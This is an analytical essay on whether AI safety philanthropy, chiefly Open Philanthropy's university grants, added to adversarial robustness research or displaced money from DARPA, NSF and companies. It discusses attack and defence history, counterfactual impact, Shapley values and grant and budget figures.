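# Did AI safety philanthropy add to adversarial robustness research, or pay for work already under way?

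## Adversarial robustness research and its funders

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Research on it grew quickly from around 2014, mostly using programs that classify photographs. Technology companies fund this research, as do two US government agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). From 2015, it also received some charitable money from donors who worry more about the harm that far more capable AI systems might do than about misclassified photographs.

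### Attacks, defences and benchmarks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered version a gibbon, although the two look the same to a human. Its confidence was 57.7% in the panda and 99.3% in the gibbon, according to *Adversarial machine learning and its dangers*, a post on the blog of the German university HdM Stuttgart.

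The noise looks random, but the attacker calculates it. For every number in the image, the attacker works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the model's error, then moves the number one tiny step in that direction. The added noise is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's internal settings, J a measure of error and ε the size of the step. In the panda picture, ε was about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. One such step has almost no effect, but an image holds a great many numbers, and the effects add up because every step is chosen to raise the error.

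Adversarial training is the obvious remedy: make altered inputs of this kind during training and teach the model to get them right. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with images of handwritten digits, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work has used. The trainer looks for the settings θ that minimise the average, over the data, of

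max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where S is the set of alterations that the attacker may make and L is again the error. An attacker solves the inner problem, finding the worst permitted alteration δ for each image, and the trainer then adjusts the model to withstand it. With a stronger attack than the single step of 2014 doing the inner work, their best model still classified 46% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

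That 46% is a score against the attacks the researchers tried. Mądry and colleagues conjectured, with experimental support, that no other attack of the same general type would do much better, but they could not rule out some rare alteration that would. A certified defence rules this out by proving that, for a given input, no alteration within a stated size changes the model's output. Such proofs are hard to produce for large networks and usually cover only small alterations.

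When a defence has no proof of robustness, the evidence for it depends on how hard testers try to break it, and for some years they did not try hard enough. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, reported that other researchers soon broke most published defences. The field responded with benchmarks such as RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every submitted model with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 186 of its models. The most robust one on the main CIFAR-10 track correctly classifies 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model, which has no defence, reaches 99.5% on untouched images. Robustness has therefore improved since 2017, but with some loss of accuracy on untouched images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still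 describe even this "toy" version of the problem, in which alterations are small and strictly bounded, as largely unsolved. A shortage of open problems therefore did not limit the effect of new grants.

### Where the field came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tested, they could produce a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered version as an "ostrich". Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks trained on entirely different data, so the effect was hard to dismiss as a quirk of one model.

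The author lists of these early papers show how far industry was involved. The 2013 paper had seven authors. Three listed Google as their employer, two New York University, one both New York University and Facebook, and one, Ian Goodfellow, the University of Montreal. By the time of the panda paper a year later, Goodfellow had also joined Google, where both of his co-authors worked. Author lists can't establish who paid for the research, since companies support university groups and governments support students. Still, if all of a paper's authors worked at Google, that is fair evidence that Google was paying.

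Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns*, with good reason, that adversarial machine learning began before 2014. Researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of an email could get it past a spam filter, and by 2007 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The study of such attacks on deep neural networks began in 2013, and a recent theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), credits Szegedy and his co-authors with the first observation in that area. The later grants supported this work on deep networks, so 2013 is the start date to use when assessing them. By then, a community of security researchers already knew about the problem and had its own reasons to work on it.

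Safety philanthropy, meaning private charitable money given to reduce risks from advanced AI, arrived in the summer of 2015. On 1 July Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups would share grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a funder that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first to explicitly seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists winning projects on machine ethics, autonomous weapons and the economics of automation. One project on the list, by Fuxin Li, is recognisably about robustness. Li proposed to study deep image-recognition networks and noted that "slight pixel-level perturbations", invisible to people, sharply raised their error rates. This appears to be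 the earliest safety philanthropy grant to touch on robustness, and it came a year and a half after the paper by Szegedy and his co-authors. It was not typical of that year's awards, since Open Philanthropy remarked that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects.

By then the field was growing without much help from AI safety philanthropy. At the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 new papers on defences and related questions from the previous two years. Universities were also doing more of the research. The five researchers who wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training were all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When Carlini and eight colleagues wrote their advice on testing defences in 2019, four of the nine worked at Google Brain, three at MIT and two at the University of Tübingen.

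### Why people worried about advanced AI took an interest

The long-run worry is that a very capable system will act in ways its designers did not intend, and until the mid-2010s machine-learning researchers had few ways to study this in experiments. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to change that by recasting the worry as a list of practical research problems about accidents. Dario Amodei already had a connection to a funder, having helped Open Philanthropy review the 2015 applications. Adversarial examples suited this programme because they show that a model can pass every ordinary test and still fail on inputs that no person would think to check, and researchers can already measure the failure. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called them "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short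 term". Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) put robustness first among four problems in a research agenda for the safety of machine learning, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, chose adversarial examples as a subject for its introductory briefs on AI safety. The connection between a misclassified image and a system that escapes its designers' intentions is far from certain, but a funder only had to think it likely enough to justify a grant.

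### How the money reaches a laboratory

At DARPA, a programme manager defines a problem, calls for bids and picks teams, which then work under contract towards agreed milestones. The agency's main effort on adversarial robustness was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that aimed to build defences that hold against broad classes of attack. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, sets out the aims, and the agency invites prospective bidders to a meeting on 6 February 2019, ahead of the formal call. DARPA's *GARD* lists IBM, Google Research and the University of Chicago among those who built the programme's public testing tools, so a government programme supported some of the research that companies carried out in this field.

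Researchers mostly initiate the projects that NSF funds. A professor writes a proposal, other scientists review it, and an NSF programme officer considers their reviews alongside the budget and the competing proposals. The money goes to the university, usually for several years, and pays largely for doctoral students and part of the professor's time. The professor reports on progress each year but doesn't have to deliver a particular product. Many proposals that reviewers like get no funding. These matter when assessing what a private grant added, because they are good projects that another funder might make possible.

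Companies fund adversarial robustness research in two ways. They employ their own researchers, as Google did from the start, and give them computers and considerable freedom to publish. They also give university groups gifts that are typically modest, come with few conditions and leave little public record beyond a line of thanks in a paper. In-house research competes with universities for the same small pool of people. OpenAI ended its 2017 article on adversarial examples by inviting interested readers to work there.

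Philanthropic funders in this field have mostly chosen individual researchers to support. At Open Philanthropy, a staff member called the "grant investigator" looks into a researcher's work and makes the case for support, and the foundation then recommends a grant to the researcher's university. Its grant notices name Aleksander Mądry, the lead author of the 2017 paper, at MIT; David Wagner at UC Berkeley; Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon; and Dimitris Tsipras, a co-author of Mądry's who was then early in his career, at Stanford. All four grants ran for three years, and each notice describes the purpose as research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety".

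The 2015 competition had worked more like NSF. Nearly 300 applicants sent in proposals, a panel chose among them, and the winners had to report once a year. Universities could take at most 15% for overheads, the general costs of buildings and administration, which is well below what they usually charge on government awards. A dollar given on those terms therefore buys more research than a dollar of federal money. The four kinds of funder also sometimes work together, as when NSF later ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

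A foundation that picks the best researchers on a subject by name will tend to choose people whom DARPA, NSF and the companies would also like to support, so it may pay for work that others would have funded. Open Philanthropy faced a similar problem in 2015, when it helped fund a grant competition. Its staff thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals it paid for would have won money from the competition without its grant, because the rest of the budget was fixed. They also thought it "relatively likely" that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though they doubted that most would. They did not consider this a major concern, partly because they hoped that a successful competition would draw talented people into the field.

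That may have been a reasonable bet in 2015, when hardly anyone was offering academics money for AI safety. It was less clearly reasonable for the later grants on adversarial robustness, which had an established literature and several other funders. Those grants could have paid for excellent research and still changed very little, if the same people would have done it anyway.

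## How to work out what a grant added

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the value of the world with the grant minus the value of the world without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as

CounterfactualImpact(Agent) = Value(World) − Value(World/Agent),

where World/Agent is the same world without that agent. For the grants at issue here, the agent is a funder and the value is useful research on adversarial robustness. Nobody can observe the world without the grant, so every estimate of what a grant added rests partly on a guess about what people would otherwise have done.

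Crediting a funder with every paper its grant paid for, or with a share of them if several funders paid, doesn't remove the need to guess what would have happened without the grant. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to weigh it down. Five people are on hand, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five go to the mine and divide the credit equally, each is credited with saving twenty people, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, no more miners are saved and the ten people elsewhere die.

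Under Parfit's own rule, an act benefits people only if it leaves them better off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. It doesn't matter how directly the act led to the result. A foundation thanked in several papers may have added nothing to them, like the fifth rescuer, and a funder not mentioned in any paper may have drawn an author into the field years earlier.

### Five things a grant can do

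The simplest effect of a grant is extra research that nobody would have done without it. For example, a laboratory takes on a doctoral student it could not otherwise have paid, and the student writes papers that nobody would otherwise have written. Economists call the results that depend on a programme its additionality.

Displacement is the part of a grant that replaces money the same work would have received anyway. *The fungibility question*, by GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends grants mainly in global health, compares it to buying a gift from a wedding list. If a great-aunt buys the toaster, another guest who had planned to buy it will not. The couple gets one toaster either way, and the other guest can spend the money on something else.

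Crowding in is the opposite, when one funder's money causes another to spend more on the same subject. On the wedding list, guests who have bought six of the twelve place settings give the next guest a reason to complete the set. A first grant to a laboratory might produce results that persuade NSF's reviewers to back a larger project. The good that the other funder's extra money would have done elsewhere has to be subtracted. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the invented example of a charity that buys $5,000 of "magic pills", leading a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would have saved 250 in its usual use, so the charity has added 750.

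Steering means changing what researchers work on without changing how much research they do. A professor with secure funding might accept a grant on robustness and move two students onto it from a project on privacy. The grant then adds to robustness research by taking the same amount away from privacy research, so the total amount of computer science research stays the same. That shift may be the whole purpose of the grant if the funder thinks robustness matters much more than privacy.

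A grant can also make research happen sooner. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) gives a clear example, though it concerns bednets rather than research. GiveWell followed up five cases in which the Against Malaria Foundation had considered paying for nets but did not. In one, another funder stepped in within a couple of months. In two, the nets came six to nine months late, and in the other two the delays were at least eighteen months and about three years. GiveWell had not established that a lack of money was the main cause of every delay.

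The amount of displacement in those five cases depends on when it is measured. There was displacement in one case after three months and in three after a year. By the middle of 2016, other funders had put up at least some of the money in all five. Research is similar. Cotton-Barratt points out in an essay on the returns to research for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that work nobody does now is likely to get done later. A grant then adds the time by which it brought the result forward, which may be short in a fast-growing field. If a laboratory had not written a particular paper on adversarial training in 2018, another group might well have written something similar in 2019.

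### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A foundation gives a grant G of $330,000 to a university laboratory for work on adversarial robustness. A share s of the grant replaces money that the laboratory would have had for the same work. That frees the other funder's money, and a share r of the freed money still goes to robustness somewhere. The net addition to robustness research is

G × [(1 − s) + s × r].

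Let s be 0.6 and r be 0.5. Then $198,000 of the grant replaces other money, and the remaining $132,000 is new to the laboratory. The other funder gives half of the $198,000 it saves to a different robustness group, and the other half leaves the field. The net addition is $132,000 plus $99,000, or $231,000. The following table gives the result for other values.

| Share displaced (s) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
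|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $264,000 | $297,000 | $323,400 |
| 0.6 | $132,000 | $231,000 | $310,200 |
| 0.9 | $33,000 | $181,500 | $300,300 |

Writing the formula as G × [1 − s × (1 − r)] makes the pattern in the table clearer. The subject loses money only when the grant displaces other money and that money then goes elsewhere. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the amount added by only about $23,000 if r is 0.9, but by $231,000 if r is zero. So a critic who proves that NSF would have supported the laboratory anyway must still find out what NSF did with the money before concluding that the foundation's gift added nothing.

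The formula measures only dollars, but a dollar that moves from a funder's first choice to its next choice may buy somewhat weaker research. It also gives no value to freed money that leaves robustness. That is correct for measuring robustness research but would be unfair in judging the foundation's effect on the world, because the displaced money still does some good elsewhere. The formula would also need another term to include crowding in. If the grant also led the university to buy the laboratory $50,000 of computers, with money that another department would have spent, the net addition would rise to $281,000.

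When a grant steers a laboratory into robustness from another field, s covers only the robustness money that the grant displaced. Suppose the laboratory would otherwise have had the same $330,000 from another source for work on privacy. The grant has then displaced no robustness money, so s is zero and robustness gains the full amount. Counting all the laboratory's alternative income as displaced would give the wrong answer for robustness, although it might give the right one for computer science as a whole.

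### What would settle s and r

For a single grant, s is often a probability. If the laboratory had a proposal under review at NSF for the same work and amount, with a 60% chance of success, NSF would have paid for either all of the work or none of it. With r at 0.5, the foundation's grant added $165,000 if the proposal would have succeeded and $330,000 if it would have failed. The weighted average is again $231,000. A funder can sensibly use that average in advance, or to judge a collection of similar grants afterwards, but it does not describe what happened in any one laboratory.

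GiveWell has estimated such probabilities for years. In 2018 it thought there was about a 70% chance that a further programme of preventive malaria drugs would go unfunded without the charity it recommended, but only about a 40% chance for a further distribution of bednets, since more donors pay for nets. In the formula above, s would be about 0.3 for the drugs and 0.6 for the nets. GiveWell later estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in to fund the drug programme in the Nigerian state of Sokoto, and a 65% chance in Togo. It also judged that those funders' money would otherwise do about 14% as much good. With 0.14 in place of r, displacement would reduce a grant's effect by 17% in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. GiveWell's own calculations are more detailed, but it cites this difference as an important reason why the programme looks much less cost-effective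 in Togo.

When a reader asked where such probabilities came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has had trouble improving on them. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, it scored its progress on understanding its effects on other funders at five out of ten. It had commissioned a $197,000 outside review but had not begun most of the other work it had planned, partly because cuts to American aid were changing what other donors would do. GiveWell recommended about $340 million of grants in 2024 and still can't measure s well, so any precise value of s for a few university grants deserves suspicion.

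The best evidence for narrowing the range would come from researchers whom a foundation seriously considered and then turned down. If they soon found other money for the same project, s is high. Without such cases, an investigator can look at the laboratory's other awards at the time of the grant, the proposals it had under review, and whether the professor was already writing papers on the subject. It would be strong evidence of displacement if the professor had turned down a DARPA contract because the foundation's money had arrived, and strong evidence against it if the professor had just lost a grant and was about to let two students go. Studies in other sciences have compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, and these can at least suggest what values of s are normal.

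The value of r depends on what the other funder does with money the laboratory no longer needs. If NSF has set aside a fixed sum for robustness, the money goes to the next proposal on robustness and r is close to one. A general panel on machine learning might give it to a project on speech recognition instead, so r is nearer to robustness's usual share of that panel's awards. A company that decides not to make a gift may keep the money, in which case r is zero. Budget lines and lists of unsuccessful proposals are therefore useful evidence, but funders seldom publish the lists.

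### Small funders and marginal effects

A funder's share of the spending in a field doesn't determine its marginal effect, meaning the difference its money made to the total. In a field that spends $50 million a year, one foundation might supply $25 million for projects that the government would otherwise have paid for. If the government then spends what it saves on roads, the foundation has a 50% share but has added nothing to the field's total. Another foundation might supply only $1.5 million, or 3%, but add the full amount because it supports research that nobody else would.

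An effect can also be real but too small to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a shared cart. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which he can't notice, but together the pints relieve his thirst. Parfit thinks it is a mistake to dismiss an act because its effect on each person is imperceptible. Likewise, ten papers that a foundation caused are a real addition to a field of hundreds, even though the field might look much the same without them.

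The size of the field does matter, however, because research usually has diminishing returns. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so each further million dollars buys less than the one before. A common way to model this makes the value of a field's research grow with the logarithm of its total funding:

V = k × ln(F),

where F is total funding and k a constant that sets the scale. Adding $1.5 million a year to a $5 million field raises V by k × ln(6.5/5), or 0.262k. Adding the same sum to a $50 million field raises it by k × ln(51.5/50), or 0.030k. The gift to the small field yields about nine times more.

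On this model, a small funder makes a small difference to a large field as a whole. That does not show whether its grant was worthwhile, because each additional dollar in the $50 million field has the same return whether a foundation or DARPA supplies it. A $1.5 million grant should be compared with other uses of the same money.

The logarithm can also convert money into time. Suppose the $50 million field is growing by 30% a year, another invented figure, and the foundation keeps its gifts at 3% on top of everyone else's. The field then stays about six weeks ahead of where it would have been without the gifts. Six weeks of progress across the whole field could be a good return on 3% of its budget.

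There is a reasonable argument for the logarithmic curve. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Each doubling of total resources then solves a new set of problems about as valuable as the last. The history of science gives this some support. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Cotton-Barratt cites, observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, as a logarithmic curve predicts. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though there may be other reasons for that.

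Cotton-Barratt calls the curve a first approximation and warns that it can fail at the beginning and end of a field, and that returns at the beginning may be higher. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square-root relation in young fields, using counts of leading contributors as a rough measure of progress. If a square root replaces the logarithm, the gift to the $5 million field yields about three times as much as the gift to the $50 million one. The factor of nine is therefore much less certain than the direction of the effect. This caveat applies to research on attacks against deep networks, which was a young field when the first safety grants arrived.

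Cotton-Barratt's argument also depends on the assumption that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. That may not hold for adversarial robustness, since so much later work built on the form of adversarial training that Mądry and his co-authors published in 2017. In such a field, average returns matter less than whether a grant affected the most valuable result. Even a small chance of affecting it could justify a small grant. Parfit makes the general point with the example of voting. One vote may have only a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but the result affects about two hundred million people, so the expected benefit can exceed the trouble of voting.

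The logarithmic model also treats all the money in a field as interchangeable, but a small grant may pay for work that the large funders won't. A government programme that pays for agreed milestones may not fund a young researcher who wants two years to think about a question with no obvious customer. If $49 million of the field's $50 million cannot go to that question, an extra $1.5 million is added to only $1 million, and the same curve gives a gain about thirty times what it would be in the field as a whole. That multiple overstates the grant's value, since k ought to be smaller too, because answering one neglected question is presumably worth less than progress across the field.

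GiveWell takes seriously the related possibility that philanthropy is at its best when it proves new ideas that governments later adopt. It considers this too hard to model, so it leaves it out of its calculations and weighs it by judgement. Making this claim for a robustness grant would require specific evidence, such as a rejected proposal or a call for bids whose terms excluded the research question. Without such evidence, any funder could look important by defining the field narrowly enough.

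### When two funders can claim the same research

Counterfactual reasoning gives odd totals when several funders are involved. Suppose a project will produce 100 units of value, and a foundation and NSF would each have paid its entire cost if the other had not. Each then has a counterfactual impact of zero, although the project needed at least one of them. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time, so the world would still have had it if one of them had never lived.

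Now suppose the project costs $660,000 and each funder has only $330,000 to give. Neither can fund it alone, so each can truthfully claim all 100 units, and the claims add up to 200. They also make the project look too cheap, because each funder reports 100 units for $330,000, but repeating the project would cost $660,000.

Parfit accepts both results. If four rescuers are all needed to save a hundred miners, he lets each say that he saved a hundred with the help of the others. When either party would have sufficed, he also asks whether the parties made a difference as a group. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him. Parfit defines the responsible group as the smallest one that would have changed the result if all its members had acted differently.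 For the project that either NSF or the foundation would have funded alone, that group is both funders.

Sempere prefers to change the way of keeping score. The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total among the participants. Imagine the funders arriving one at a time, credit each with the value it adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. With two funders, A and B, the value credited to A is

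½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the value that a given set of funders would produce. If either funder would have paid for the whole project, A adds 100 when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, an average of 50. If the project needs both, A adds nothing when first and 100 when second, again an average of 50.

The same method works on the $330,000 grant. The foundation alone would have put $330,000 into robustness, and the other funder alone $198,000. Together they put in $429,000, because half of the freed $198,000 stayed in robustness. The foundation's Shapley value is $280,500, the average of $330,000 and its counterfactual impact of $231,000. The other funder's is $148,500, and the two add up to $429,000. The foundation's Shapley value is larger than its counterfactual impact because the counterfactual takes the other funder's plans as given,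 while the Shapley calculation does not.

Shapley credits always add up to the total, and funders in identical positions get identical credit. A funder can't increase its credit by waiting to give last. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* explains that when two donors would each fill the same gap, each has a reason to hide its plans and let the other pay. GiveWell's ideal solution is for them to be open about their plans and split the cost equally, which is also how the Shapley value splits the credit.

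Sempere argues that the method leads to better decisions too. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and can either fund a joint project worth 15 or fund separate projects worth 10 each. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so neither gains by switching to a separate project. But each has a Shapley value of only 7.5, so donors who maximise Shapley values would choose the separate projects and produce 20 in total. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation.

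That is too strong, because Shapley values face the same difficulty with Parfit's miners as equal shares do. If five people go to the mine, symmetry gives each a Shapley value of twenty lives. A rescuer who maximised that number would join the other four and leave ten people to die elsewhere. Defenders can answer that the other four have already decided, so the calculation should treat their choices as fixed. But that leaves only one agent, and Sempere notes that with one agent the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. For Alice and Bob, Parfit would leave the score unchanged and tell each to ask whether the two of them could do better together.

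The equal split is a serious defect when the question is how much research a gift caused. The foundation's Shapley value is 50 whether its withdrawal would have changed nothing or ended the project, and those are the two most important cases to distinguish when assessing safety philanthropy. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit among funders who planned together, or to checking that their separate claims do not add up to more than they achieved.

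Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 people for vaccination by a state health service. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. Anyone applying the method to robustness research would have to decide whether to count DARPA and NSF as two funders or one government, and whether to count the university and the professor as participants.

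The calculation also requires more guesses with each added participant. With DARPA, NSF, the companies and one foundation, it needs the value of the research that each of sixteen possible combinations would have produced, including no funders at all. Only one of those combinations existed, so the others have to be guessed. The plain counterfactual requires only one guess, about what would have happened if the other three funders had carried on without the foundation.

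## Budget records: how much each funder spent

Budgets can show whether other funders had enough money to make a grant unnecessary, but not what would have happened without it. In budget records, "funding" can refer to several stages. A US agency first asks Congress for money for a fiscal year, which starts in October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Congress then appropriates a sum that may be larger or smaller than the request. The agency awards contracts and grants from that sum, and the recipients spend the money over the next few years. A foundation doesn't need money from Congress and usually publishes only the award.

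Recipients can take a long time to spend an award. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, gives an unusually full history of one grant in *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. In August 2022 the university received $200,000 for three years of research led by Chaowei Xiao. By March 2024 Xiao had moved to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and the remaining $180,707 went with him. His group had spent less than 10% of the grant in about a year and a half, compared with about half at an even pace. Nearly all the available figures for this field are requests or awards, so they show what a funder committed but only roughly when the money paid for research.

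### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made at least sixteen awards to universities for adversarial robustness or something very close to it. Many of its grant notices are undated. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* and *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* give two of the missing dates. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an entry on a website that compiles grant records, gives the date of two awards to Stanford.

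| Researcher | University | Amount awarded | Term | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Not given | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
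| Aditi Raghunathan, later award | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | 3 years | After August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | 3 years | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | 3 years | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
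| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | 3 years | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | 3 years | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, first award | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | 3 years | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | 3 years | August 2022 | Good Ventures |
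| Cihang Xie, second award | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Not given | January 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan, first award | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Not given | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Total | | $6,606,648 | | | |

The date of Raghunathan's first award is an inference. In the notice for her Carnegie Mellon grant, Open Philanthropy mentions supporting her in August 2021, which most likely refers to her postdoctoral award at Berkeley.

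Mądry's grant makes up more than a fifth of the total, and most of the others are much smaller. Among the thirteen awards with a stated three-year term, the median is $330,000, or $110,000 a year. Xie's second award was $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students in his laboratory, but Open Philanthropy did not state how long the money was meant to last. If it covered one year, each student cost $57,000, and a typical grant supported about two students for its whole term. At that price, all sixteen awards together would pay for about 116 years of student work, and Mądry's would support eight students at a time.

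The two Stanford awards are for exactly the same amount, so someone may have entered one grant twice. There were probably two grants, because Longterm Wiki quotes a notice that names Santurkar. The website's automatic check doesn't settle this, because it matched her award to the entry for Tsipras, which has the same university, amount and date. If there was only one grant, the total falls to $6.3 million.

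Several other awards were partly about robustness. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, in December 2019 Jacob Steinhardt's group received $1,111,000 over three years for students to work on robustness, value learning, aggregating people's preferences, and other subjects. Open Philanthropy also gave $45,000 for a project led by Stephen Casper on latent adversarial training. This method only just fits the usual definition of adversarial robustness, because it disturbs a language model's internal signals during training, whereas ordinary adversarial training alters the model's inputs. The smallest payment was a $2,351 contract under which Open Philanthropy reimbursed Steinhardt and three others for the technology costs of studying attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen.

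The total rises to $6.9 million if we count a quarter of Steinhardt's award and all of the two smaller sums, and to $7.8 million if we count his award in full. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes a harder case, a $1,433,000 grant for a philosophy fellowship, competition prizes and a workshop on adversarial robustness. The workshop was probably a small part of the grant, but adding the whole grant to the $7.8 million still gives only $9.2 million. The list may be missing other awards, particularly to professors whose notices don't mention robustness, so $6.6 million is more reliable as a minimum than as a maximum.

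Spread over three years, the sixteen awards come to $2.2 million a year. That is a high estimate for a typical year because the awards did not all start together. The known starting dates run from January 2021 to January 2023. If the undated grants began in the same period, the average from 2021 to 2025 would be about $1.3 million a year.

The three Tübingen groups received $1,465,000, or 22% of this money, and a German professor would normally look to German or European public funders before NSF. American universities received the other $5.1 million. Six awards, worth $2.6 million, were explicitly for early-career researchers. Such researchers have usually had little time to win other grants, so a large public budget for their subject is weaker evidence that they could have found other funding.

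### DARPA's money for GARD

GARD was DARPA's main programme on adversarial robustness. *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the agency's budget book for basic research, shows nothing for GARD in fiscal 2018, a planned $6.1 million in fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.244 million in fiscal 2020. DARPA attributed the increase to faster work on defences and to the first version of a testbed. The $6.1 million probably reached few researchers in fiscal 2019, because DARPA met prospective bidders only in February 2019, four months after the fiscal year began, and the Pentagon has two years to commit its research money.

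DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the GARD programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025, because the work was finishing.

There is no readily available total for GARD, and the amounts for fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023 are missing. If m is the average for those three years in millions of dollars, the total is

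6.1 + 17.2 + 3m + 10 = 33.3 + 3m.

A plausible lower value for m is $10 million, since DARPA was unlikely to spend less in the middle of the programme than it requested for the final year. For an upper value, a good comparison is Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme on the safety of autonomous systems that learn. *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), DARPA's companion book for applied research, lists Assured Autonomy's budget as $15.7 million in fiscal 2018, $17.5 million in fiscal 2019 and a requested $25.6 million in fiscal 2020. GARD's total is $63 million if m is $10 million and $110 million if m is $25.6 million.

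The best single guess for GARD's total budget is about $85 million, which assumes that it stayed at its fiscal 2020 level of $17.2 million a year. Other established programmes in the basic-research book had similar annual budgets. DARPA put $19 million to $21 million a year into Synergistic Discovery and Design, which used data to speed up scientific research, and about $16 million to $17.5 million a year into World Modelers, which built models of food and water crises. GARD's fiscal 2020 budget therefore looks typical of a DARPA research programme that is fully under way.

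The estimate relies on budget requests, which Congress does not always grant. The wider account that held GARD in 2019 received $427.8 million in fiscal 2020, 1% below the request, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a page of compiled budget data. Longer forecasts were less reliable. In March 2019 DARPA expected the account to have $382.4 million in fiscal 2024, but it later requested $311.5 million. These totals don't show what happened to GARD's own line, because an agency can cut one programme to expand another with little change in the account total.

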